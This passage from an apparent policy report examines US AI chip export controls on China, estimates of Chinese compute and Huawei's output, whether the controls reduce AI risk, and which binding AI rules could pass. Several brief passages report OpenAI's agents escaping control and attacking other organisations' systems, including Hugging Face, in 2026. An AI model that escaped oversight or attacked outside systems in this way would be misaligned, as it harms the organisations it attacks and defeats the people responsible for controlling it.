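Congress had become much less deferential by late 2026. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said the president would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wanted its military spending and continued funding for the Iran war. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance of at least a couple of the chip measures passing as high as 65 per cent.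 *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that Nvidia and AMD had been lobbying the administration in September to remove or soften the measures.

### A harm that seemed present

When BIS announced the 2022 controls, it could point to things China was already doing, such as using advanced computers to design nuclear weapons. SB 1047 addressed disasters that no AI model had yet caused. Officials may accept a large cost more readily when they can describe the harm as already happening.

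The people who designed the chip controls later said they had acted partly on a forecast about AI, which weakens this explanation. Their case was more speculative than it appeared in the official rule.

Actual harm has not produced a federal safety rule either. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and by early December Congress had passed nothing in response. Five months is a short time to write a law, and California had sued, so this could soon change. Officials may care less about whether a harm has happened than about who says the danger is real. Intelligence agencies and the armed forces have warned about China for years, while experts on AI disasters disagree in public and often work for AI companies.

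### Divisions inside the administration

The government rarely had a single view, though all six explanations assume it did. In 2023 the Commerce Department lost an internal argument over a chip similar to the A800. In 2025 Sacks favoured more sales, and the president said he was open to selling China a weaker version of the Blackwell chip, but key members of his cabinet opposed such exports.

Sources told CBS News that Teter spoke with government officials, including the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, several times a day. In November 2026, after reports that Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, disagreed over chip exports, senators wanted the two to testify together (China Money Network, 2026). That month the president publicly supported Huang's return to Nvidia, and Vice-President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure its board. Meanwhile, the Treasury and the National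 Security Council were responsible for the new restrictions on remote access.

Delegated authority makes these divisions matter more, because when a few officials can change the rule without a vote, much depends on which of them the president listens to. By the time the president decided on the H200, the White House had closed the directorate that designed the 2022 controls, and he was listening to both Sacks and Huang.

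### Which explanations survive

The next table compares the main cases on four of the six explanations. It leaves out deference, which mostly comes with the export control statute, and whether a harm seemed present, because people disagree about that in nearly every case.

| Case | Authority already in place | Aimed at an adversary | Spared US AI developers | Covered a physical product | Outcome |
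|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, 2022 to 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Adopted |
| BIS reporting proposal | Yes | No | No | No | Unfinished |
| SB 1047 | No | No | No | No | Vetoed |
| SB 53 | No | No | No | No | Passed with lighter duties |
| Diffusion rule | Yes | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Dropped |
| GAIN AI Act | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Removed from the defence bill |
| H200 decision | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Controls loosened |
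| Remote access rule, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Adopted |

The original chip controls and the H200 decision have the same four answers but opposite outcomes, so these columns must leave out whatever caused the policy to change. The obvious candidates are the president, his advisers, and what he hoped to get from China and Nvidia.

Existing authority and a foreign adversary are the best-supported explanations, and they seem to have worked together. Existing authority let a small group of officials act before the companies could organise. The adversary gave those officials a reason that both Republicans and Democrats accepted, and it helps explain why the licence requirement for China outlasted a change of president. The reporting proposal and the GAIN AI Act show that neither was enough alone.

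It is much harder to judge whether sparing American developers mattered separately. Nearly every rule aimed at China also spared them, so the outcomes fit both explanations. The closest test is the diffusion rule's control on model weights, which imposed security duties on the developers. BIS dropped that control along with most of the rule, so the case is weak evidence either way.

The physical nature of chips probably affected how BIS wrote and enforced the rules more than whether it could adopt them. The effect of deference is hard to separate from that of authority, since the 2018 act supplied much of both. The explanation that officials saw a present harm has the least support, because the people who designed the controls were thinking well ahead.

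Eight cases are too few to estimate how much each of the six explanations matters, since six explanations that can each be true or false of a case give 64 possible combinations. Several of the cases also involved the same officials, companies and months, so they are not independent. Any ranking of the explanations should therefore be tentative.

If the three chip measures in the 2026 defence bill become law, Congress will have imposed strict controls on China without relying on BIS to choose them, which would make existing authority look less essential. But the measures gained support after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, so their passage would also fit Wilson's view that a scandal can temporarily defeat a powerful company.

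## What the controls have done, and whether they reduce risk from AI

Most congressional supporters of the chip controls want to keep China behind in AI. Some people who fear AI more than they fear China also support the controls, hoping that a longer American lead would leave more time to make the technology safe. By late 2026, researchers had measured Chinese computing power well enough to judge roughly whether China was behind and by how much. There is far less evidence that anyone is using the lead to make AI safer.

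### Shares of the world's AI computing power

The United States had nearly 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2026) study of data centres. China probably had about 9 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of that year, based on Epoch AI's median estimate that smuggled chips provided about a third of China's total and 3 per cent of the world's.

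Those shares would give the United States about eight times as much computing power as China, and more recent estimates are close to that. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) puts the ratio at nine to one. The China analyst Dan Wang puts it at roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026). Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December, forecasts six or seven to one for 2027 unless Washington enforces the controls more strictly.

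The estimates differ partly because Chinese companies use many chips outside China. If ByteDance rents 50,000 chips in Malaysia, a researcher can count them by location or by user. Rhodium counts all the computing power available to Chinese firms, wherever it is. In October, before BIS restricted remote access, ServerNews, a Russian trade site relaying the South China Morning Post, forecast that the rented part would be 1 million H100-equivalents for 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

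ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts compute in H100-equivalents. This measure leaves out memory and software, which often slow a chip down in practice.

### Huawei's chips, memory and tools

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated Huawei's output by adding up the chips that each of its sources of memory could support. The total rose from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's chips are also much less powerful. Measured in H100-equivalents, its 2026 output would be 880,000 to Nvidia's 23 million, which is less than 4 per cent as much computing power, or 6 per cent at the top of Epoch's range.

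Other estimates for 2026 are similar or lower. The Council on Foreign Relations puts Huawei's output at 4 per cent of Nvidia's, falling to 2 per cent in 2027. Hudson Institute testimony to Congress in June cited a figure of 1 to 2 per cent of American production.

Huawei's best chip in 2026, the Ascend 950DT, has about the same memory speed as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, but only about half its computing speed. This is partly because SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines. SMIC's best process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect SMIC to get beyond the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process before the end of the decade.

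China has still bought many chipmaking tools. The House Select Committee on the CCP reported in October 2025 that five leading toolmakers sold China $38 billion of equipment in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022. The controls have restricted the quality of the tools China can buy much more than the quantity. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Chinese factories can still get some of ASML's deep ultraviolet immersion machines, which the MATCH Act would ban.

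Huawei's biggest shortage is currently memory. Before BIS restricted foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024, Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks of it, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. The table shows Epoch's estimate of the memory in that year's 1.5 million chips.

| Source of memory | Huawei AI chips in 2026 |
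|---|---|
| Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only about a sixth of the chips use Chinese HBM. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. This estimate allows for HBM production at CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, to rise from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Huawei's output would reach 3.2 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028 if measured by memory speed instead of calculation speed, so the shortage is a little less severe for running models than for training them.

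Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 113,000 Ascend chips in operation, equal to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. They counted and measured the cooling units visible in satellite images to estimate how much heat the buildings could shed, then how much electricity the computers inside could use, and then how many chips that would power.

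Horinger is probably one of the three largest AI data centres in China. The world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power. Horinger could still perform 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks at 40 per cent of its peak speed. The controls have not stopped China from training very large models, but Chinese developers can train far fewer of them and run fewer experiments beforehand.

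DeepSeek's experience suggests that Huawei's Ascend chips are more useful for running models than for training them. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026) quoted DeepSeek as saying that the Ascend 950 was already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Training on Chinese chips may be improving too. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examined in August whether that claim was plausible.

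### The gap between American and Chinese models

The gap between the best American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in chips. MeriTalk reported that Stanford's AI Index had the top American model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) described the same report. By November, Wang thought American laboratories were six to nine months ahead. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the lead at up to nine months.

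These figures may not conflict. If the top score on a test rises by 5.4 per cent a year, a lead of 2.7 per cent equals six months of progress. The gap may also have widened between March and November. Ahmed points to the export controls and to a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Comparisons of released models also leave out those that laboratories haven't released, so the true gap could be larger.

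RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) forecast that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, while the United States would keep its advantage in total chips. As of early 2026, that forecast was about right. A country with nine times the chips can run far more copies of a model, even if a rival has one nearly as good.

### Why the effect of the controls is hard to isolate

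None of these numbers shows what China would have had without the controls. Several things blur the comparison:

- **Stockpiles.** Chinese companies bought chips and memory before each rule took effect. High-Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, had 1,000 AI chips by 2019 and spent roughly $180 million on two data centres, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.
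- **Smuggling and renting.** China has had much more American computing power than the rules intended. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, put the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up there at more than 1.5 gigawatts, about five times the capacity of Horinger's AI buildings.
- **Start dates.** BIS restricted HBM, the H20 and large-scale renting only between late 2024 and late 2026. Chinese models released in 2025 and 2026 therefore mostly reflect weaker rules than those now in force.
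- **Chinese policy.** Beijing has subsidised its own chip industry since 2014 and discouraged companies from buying the H20 and H200. Some of China's shortage of American chips is its government's choice.

American companies also have more money to spend, and would have built more data centres than Chinese ones even without the controls. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, according to Brookings. But DeepSeek's chief executive said his company had never been short of money and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", as quoted by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours the controls. DeepSeek had a wealthy parent, so his remark may not apply to smaller Chinese start-ups.

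Forecasts of China's computing power under looser or stricter controls give some idea of the controls' effect. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. That is more than three times Epoch AI's figure for Huawei's whole output in 2026. Rhodium estimates that ending H200 licences and strictly enforcing against smuggling and renting would raise the American advantage in 2027 from 6:1 to 12:1. Both calculations assume that Chinese firms would otherwise get the chips, but so far Beijing has let them buy very few H200s.

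The controls have very likely greatly reduced China's computing power. Their effect on the quality of Chinese models is much less certain, because developers can make up for some of the shortage with better methods, rented chips and distillation.

### Slowing China, slowing AI and making AI safer

Nearly all this evidence is about whether the controls slow China. It shows little about whether they slow AI development as a whole or make AI safer.

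The controls probably don't slow AI much overall. Factories can make only so many advanced chips a year, and when Nvidia can't sell one to Alibaba, it can usually sell it to an American company. Three million H200s would be about 13 per cent of the computing power Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. If those chips go to American buyers instead of Chinese ones, the world has just as much computing power, and the leading developers may have more of it. Lost sales may leave Nvidia a little less to spend on research, but its total revenue has grown fast while the controls have been in place.

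Slowing China could reduce risk directly, because a Chinese developer with fewer chips is less likely to build a system it can't control, and the Chinese armed forces have less AI to use. This matters most to people who expect Chinese developers to be more careless than American ones. Slowing China does nothing about accidents at American companies, and the worst known loss of control in 2026 was at OpenAI. Parrack notes that OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents.

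### The argument from lead time

People who support chip controls for the sake of safety usually expect a less direct benefit. They argue that the controls widen the American lead over China, that a wider lead gives American developers time, and that developers or the government will use that time for safety. The argument fails if any of these claims is false.

The evidence supports the claim about the lead fairly well for computing power but less well for models. The United States has had several times as many chips as China for years, yet Chinese models came within a few per cent of American ones in early 2026.

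Whether more chips give a laboratory extra time depends on how much they speed up research. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so he thinks the advantage makes research about 1.9 times as fast, though that figure is a rough guess. The American laboratory could match its rival's pace, and so keep any lead in models, with about 29 per cent of its computing power (1 divided by 3.5). It could use the rest for safety, security or serving customers.

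Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it overnight by stealing model weights, copying research secrets or distilling American models. Chip controls don't prevent any of these, and the rule that would have required American developers to protect their weights abroad has been withdrawn. Parrack argues for slowing down partly to give laboratories time to improve their security.

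The value of a few months' lead also depends on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Rhodium describes a disagreement over whether full automation of this process would give the leader a decisive advantage or only a gradual one. If the advantage is decisive, a six-month lead at the right moment could determine who has to take the largest risks and how much time they have to prepare. If progress is gradual, a country can lose and regain the lead several times, and six months of extra safety work during any one of those leads matters less.

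The claim that somebody will use the time for safety is much weaker than the other two. BIS doesn't ask American developers to do anything with the advantage the controls give them. Each developer also competes with other American companies, which have the same access to chips. Suppose Anthropic is nine months ahead of DeepSeek but only one month ahead of OpenAI. If Anthropic alone spends three months on extra safety tests, OpenAI will overtake it, however far behind DeepSeek is.

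Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a version of this problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom" and that developers must slow their progress so that safety work can keep up. He had argued for years that careful companies could instead start a "race to the top". The leaders of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably to the essay. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had already taken voluntarily.

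There is some evidence of developers slowing down. Parrack notes that OpenAI has paused training and cancelled a release over safety concerns, which delayed it by weeks or months. China didn't overtake the United States in that time, so the US lead may have made it easier to pause. But OpenAI stopped after its agents had escaped and attacked other organisations' systems, and a company that was using its lead for safety would have slowed down before that.

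Others want to extend the lead rather than give any of it up. Wang's essay argues that Americans must settle their fears about AI in order to pull ahead. Anthropic's paper on American and Chinese AI in 2028 defends the controls mainly by arguing that democracies should lead and set the rules. A reader could accept that argument without thinking that the controls make any model safer.

A defender of the argument could say that the lead is necessary even if it is not enough. Rhodium summarises the view of Anthropic and its allies as that the United States can risk slowing down only if China slows too. This is a reasonable political point, since a delay is less risky when China is further behind. But the controls have been in force since 2022, and Congress has still not required a delay.

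### Whether the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency

Chinese officials and commentators mostly say the controls will fail. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said in November 2026 that China opposed the abuse of export controls because it disrupted supply chains and served no one's interests. Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, told Global Times that Washington was "merely" buying time. He said the controls might delay China's access to some chips but would speed up Chinese innovation and make foreign customers wary of American suppliers. Jensen Huang of Nvidia makes much the same case.

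Part of this is clearly right. When Chinese developers can't get Nvidia chips, they write software for Huawei's, find its faults and give Huawei a reason to fix them. Epoch AI thinks this cycle could improve Huawei's software, which is years behind Nvidia's. In August 2025 a Huawei executive said that Chinese chipmakers had largely overcome the US controls (Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*). Epoch's production figures make that hard to believe, and Chinese technology leaders were making more modest claims by January 2026, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026).

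Supporters of the controls reply that China would have built its own chip industry anyway. The Institute for Progress argues that selling China more chips would add to its computing power and do little to slow its move to domestic chips. China's refusal of the H200 fits this view. The objection is also stronger against controls on chips than against controls on tools and memory. A ban on Nvidia chips sends customers to Huawei, but Huawei can make fewer chips for them when HBM is banned too.

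Rhodium forecasts the ratio in 2030 between the computing power installed in the United States and all the computing power available to Chinese firms. Its forecasts show how much that ratio depends on Chinese chip production.

| American policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser, with Chinese firms renting from American cloud companies | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
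| Strict enforcement | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

If Chinese production grows at the same rate under either policy, strict enforcement gives the United States a larger lead. But if strict enforcement makes Chinese production grow quickly, the United States ends up with the same five-to-one lead it would have had under looser rules and slow Chinese growth, and China no longer depends on it. Nobody knows how strongly the policy affects Chinese production, and the case for strict controls beyond 2030 depends heavily on that effect.

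Epoch AI's forecast is less favourable to China. Even if China made an optimistic 18 times as much HBM in 2030 as in 2026, Huawei would produce only 12 to 18 per cent of the computing power that Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. However, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) notes that Huawei had just announced a faster version of its plans.

### Agreement between Washington and Beijing

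Critics also argue that the controls convince Beijing that American talk of AI safety is a way to hold China down. Beijing's response to Amodei's September essay supports this argument. In the essay, Amodei called for an AI slowdown and asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment. Two days later, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Chinese commerce ministry had rejected the plan. To Beijing, slowing American development a little while cutting off China's chip supply looks like a way to keep the US ahead.

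Yet the two governments have agreed on more about AI safety since the controls began than they had before. When Xi visited the White House on 24 September 2026, he urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while President Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that they still agreed to open a channel on AI safety. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue was due to meet by November.

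The strongest test of whether chip controls prevent agreement on AI came that month. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, a few days after BIS issued its remote access rule, a new control on Chinese access to chips. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The new rule had not stopped Xi from attending or from reaching an agreement.

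These agreements are thin. Neither government has announced a limit on training or a way to check what the other is doing, and the two might have gone further without the controls. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported that analysts thought AI posed a shared risk to the two countries but that competition still loomed. The controls haven't made agreement impossible, but the evidence can't show whether they make a serious agreement less likely.

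### Power in the hands of a few American companies

The controls keep chips from Chinese developers, which leaves more of the most advanced AI to a few US companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting those companies also decide how fast AI development should go. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a slowdown. Even if Amodei is sincere, an industry that regulates itself can set a pace that suits the leading company.

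Anthropic responds that the alternative could be worse, because an authoritarian government with the best models could automate repression. Having fewer developers may also make safety easier to arrange, since five companies under one legal system can agree on a standard more easily than ten companies under two. But both arguments assume that somebody can hold the American companies to account. If nobody can, the controls protect a small group of firms from foreign competition without imposing any obligations on them.

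### Chips as leverage for a later agreement

Some supporters see the controls as something to bargain with. The United States could offer China more chips, or more access to rented ones, in return for limits on dangerous AI development that both sides can check. Chips could also help with the checking, because inspectors could count them in data centres more easily than they could examine every training method. Rented chips would suit this best, because an American cloud company can cut off a customer that breaks its promises, whereas chips already in China would be hard to recover.

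The offer would have to limit American developers too, or Beijing would have little reason to see it as different from the Amodei plan. Washington would also have to convince China that it would keep its side. It has eased chip controls in exchange for rare earths and a share of Nvidia's revenue, but has not publicly offered to ease them in exchange for safety commitments. Chinese officials may reasonably expect to get the chips for a smaller concession.

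The leverage will shrink as Chinese production grows. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer training on Western chips for at least the next few years, and its forecasts for Huawei suggest China will be short of computing power until at least 2030. Under Rhodium's fast-growth forecasts, an American president would have noticeably less to offer by 2030.

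## Which binding rules on AI are politically reachable

By early December 2026, Congress was close to passing a law that would make exporters like Nvidia track the AI chips they sell abroad, while no federal proposal to make American developers report large domestic training runs was anywhere near as close to passing.

A rule is politically reachable if the political system could adopt it and keep it in force, either now or after changes that could plausibly happen soon. The AI diffusion rule met only the first condition. The Biden administration adopted it without a vote in Congress, but the next administration dropped it before companies had to comply with most of it.

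A reachable rule may still be useless or harmful. A law requiring every AI company to publish a page of safety principles would pass easily and change little. Congress could perhaps bar Chinese citizens from working in American AI laboratories, which might reduce leaks, but the laboratories would also lose many good researchers. A worldwide licence for large training runs, by contrast, might prevent a disaster, but no government is close to agreeing to one.

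### Five features that helped the chip controls

Some of the likely reasons for the success of the chip controls can serve as a checklist for other proposals:

- The rule has a foreign target, meaning that foreigners bear much of its cost or pose the threat it addresses.
- An agency already has the power to issue it.
- It has few addressees.
- It covers something officials can measure.
- Some large companies support it.

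Each proposal below gets one point for each feature it has and half a point for each feature it partly has. This method is crude because the features come from a few cases whose outcomes were already known, and nothing justifies weighting them equally. But the scores make it easier to see where a proposal differs from the chip controls.

### Tracking chips and checking who rents them

Chip location verification would require exporters to show that their chips are still where they should be. The Chip Security Act, one of three chip bills that congressional leaders want to attach to the annual defence bill, would allow several methods. Newsroom America lists inspections of data centres, statements from companies and signals from the chips themselves. These methods differ in strength, since a smuggler can sign a false statement much more easily than fake a signal's travel time.

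Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose the method and gives it up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections when they need to be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are.

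If an operator has secretly sent a tenth of its chips to China, an inspector who asks to see 30 chips, chosen at random by serial number, has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.9³⁰). But an operator with a month's warning could prepare false records or claim that the missing chips were away for repair. The inspector also needs a registry that matches serial numbers to sites, which BIS does not have for most exported chips.

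Identity checks on cloud customers would address remote access. A cloud company would have to find out who a customer is, who owns it and where its headquarters are. It could then estimate the customer's compute from the bill, without reading the customer's data. A customer that rents 5,000 H100s for 90 days and runs them at 40 per cent of their peak speed performs about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, or roughly a sixth of the 10²⁶ threshold. But a customer could split its work among several cloud companies, so an agency would have to add up their reports.

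In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and report any that trained a large model with the potential to help hackers. The proposal relied on an emergency powers law and an order President Trump had signed in January 2021. Commerce had not finished the rule when Trump returned to office in January 2025.

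The remote access rule of November 2026 imposes part of this indirectly, because an operator abroad can't tell whether its chips need a licence unless it knows which of its large customers have Chinese parents. The rule doesn't require the same check on every foreign customer, and it leaves out chips in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let BIS regulate some of that access too.

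### Protecting models from theft and copying

Security standards for model weights would require developers to protect their most capable models from theft. Developers could limit which employees can copy the weights, keep them encrypted and restrict how fast data can leave the servers. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. Copying it would take about 17 minutes at a gigabyte a second but more than 11 days at a megabyte a second, which would give the developer a better chance of noticing the theft.

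In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights and proposed five levels of security. They thought companies would need help from national security agencies to reach the highest level, which is meant to withstand the most capable foreign governments. A security rule could therefore offer developers this help along with the burdens it imposes.

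In late 2026, no general federal rule required AI developers to secure their model weights. BIS had removed the diffusion rule's control on weights, which would have set security conditions for storing them abroad. California's SB 53 makes large developers describe how they protect unreleased weights, but lets them choose the level of protection. In the defence act of December 2025, Congress told the Pentagon to develop security standards for the AI it buys. Those standards might bind developers that wanted military contracts, but no others.

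Rules against distillation would be meant to stop rivals from copying a model by training on its answers. In February 2026 Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping its rivals, accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On those figures, each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which a busy programmer could produce in a few weeks, so an official could not detect distillation with a simple limit on use.

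The government could put offenders on the Entity List, or make developers verify large accounts and report suspicious ones. Requiring a licence for all foreign access to American models would be stricter, but it would cover millions of people who use them only for everyday tasks such as writing emails. In late 2026 developers still relied mainly on their contracts and on closing accounts.

### Testing, reporting and licensing American developers

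The remaining proposals would place duties on frontier AI developers in the United States because of what their models can do.

In national-security testing, government experts would try to get an unreleased model to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, sometimes using classified knowledge that the developer lacks. The June 2026 order already invites developers to submit models for such testing. Tech Times reported that the order concerns the systems most capable of hacking, and Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that it also makes prosecuting cybercrime a priority. The administration thus presented testing partly as a defence against outside attackers, which probably made it easier to accept.

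The scheme is voluntary and opaque. Officials would not disclose who had seen the details or when companies would start using them (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The six companies that signed the September accord promised audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". At the signing, Vice-President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

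Some members of Congress want compulsory testing. In September 2025, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Energy Department test models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer that released one without taking part would have faced a penalty of at least $1 million a day. In the 2026 Senate talks, Amy Klobuchar said that any agreement must require developers to test their models with government experts, Stan reported. But Ted Cruz had cancelled a committee session planned for the summer, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

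Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported in October that Cantwell, the leading Democrat on Cruz's committee, had published her own principles. After the November elections, she was in line to chair the committee. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) described H.R. 9925, a House bill, as potentially the first comprehensive national framework for overseeing frontier AI.

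Reports on large training runs, like those in BIS's unfinished 2024 proposal, would demand much less.

The most demanding rule would require developers to get a licence before starting a large training run or releasing the resulting model, much as Nvidia needs one to ship controlled chips to China. Even sincere corporate support for such a rule can fade before a bill passes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a licensing agency to the Senate in May 2023, but two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. In June 2026 OpenAI asked for compulsory testing.

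### What the score gets wrong

The table gives each proposal's score on the five features and its status in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Foreign target | Existing power | Few addressees | Measurable object | Allied firms | Score | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location verification | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | Close to passing Congress |
| Identity checks on foreign cloud customers | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 0 | 3½ | 2024 proposal unfinished, partly covered by the remote access rule |
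| Limits on distillation | 1 | ½ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3½ | Mainly contracts and account closures |
| Security standards for weights | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ | 3 | Export control removed, state disclosure in force |
| National-security testing | ½ | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 2½ | Voluntary |
| Reports on large training runs | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2½ | Federal proposal never finished |
| Licences to train or deploy | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 0 | 1½ | No federal licence, Senate draft with a power to block release |

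Some of these scores are debatable. Location checks get a full point for existing power because BIS could make them a condition of its licences, even though Congress is writing a new law. Training reports get only half a point because critics doubted that Congress had meant the Defense Production Act to cover them. The ranking doesn't depend much on the weights. If a foreign target counted double, testing would move ahead of training reports and the rest of the ranking would stay the same.

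The score fails badly in two cases. One is the GAIN AI Act, which would get four of the five points, missing only the one for existing power, but negotiators removed it from the defence bill because the White House opposed it. The score leaves out the president's opposition, which can matter more than all five features together.

The state safety laws would get about two points. They have no foreign target and needed new legislation, and only some developers supported them. Yet California, New York and Illinois each enacted one. The score doesn't measure how much a rule requires. A low-scoring proposal can pass if legislators remove the parts that would stop a company from doing what it wants, as they did in New York.

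Identity checks are a less clear failure. The 2024 proposal scored three and a half points, which should have given it a good chance, but Commerce let it lapse. BIS adopted the remote access rule, which has a similar score, but only after the Nvidia scandal had made Chinese access to chips front-page news.

### One reporting duty, written twice

A thought experiment can separate the effect of a rule's foreign target from the effect of the duty it imposes. Suppose the Commerce Department drafts several versions of a rule, all with the same penalties. In each version, anyone covered must report any training run above 10²⁶ operations within 30 days, giving the developer's name, security measures and safety test results.

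In the foreign version, cloud companies collect and file this report for their foreign customers, while in the domestic version, American developers file it for themselves. A member of Congress could defend the foreign version as a way to find out whether China is training models on American chips. Opponents of the domestic version could call it a burden on American companies during the AI race. The foreign version therefore seems clearly easier to pass.

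Two Biden administration proposals come close to a test of whether binding AI rules are easier to adopt when they target foreigners. The January 2024 proposal covered foreign cloud customers, and the September 2024 proposal covered American developers. The administration finalized neither, so a foreign target was not enough. But the cloud proposal would have made companies verify every foreign customer, including small businesses renting a web server, whereas BIS expected the developer proposal to cover no more than 15 companies. The extra burden may have cancelled out the advantage of a foreign target.

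Later events fit the obvious prediction better. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order but kept his own 2021 order on identity checks. In November 2026, the US government restricted large-scale Chinese renting of computing power, but it still did not require reports on American training runs. The foreign version looks more reachable than the domestic one, though by less than the difference in score suggests.

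It would also be much less useful for safety, because American companies train most frontier models and a report limited to foreign customers would leave those models out. A French company renting chips in a Virginia data center would have to disclose its safety tests, but an American company in the same data center would not.

A third version would drop the word "foreign" and make cloud companies report every customer above the threshold. It could use the same form and billing records. It would cover OpenAI and Anthropic when they rent chips, though not a company like Google that trains in its own data centres. A legislature that had already adopted the foreign-customer version would need to change little of the text, but the change would lose the votes of everyone who had supported the rule only because of China.

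### If China fell far behind

If by 2032 Chinese developers are five years behind, Huawei makes 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, and hardly anyone in Washington expects China to catch up, the chip controls will have lost much of their political support. Some would probably survive.

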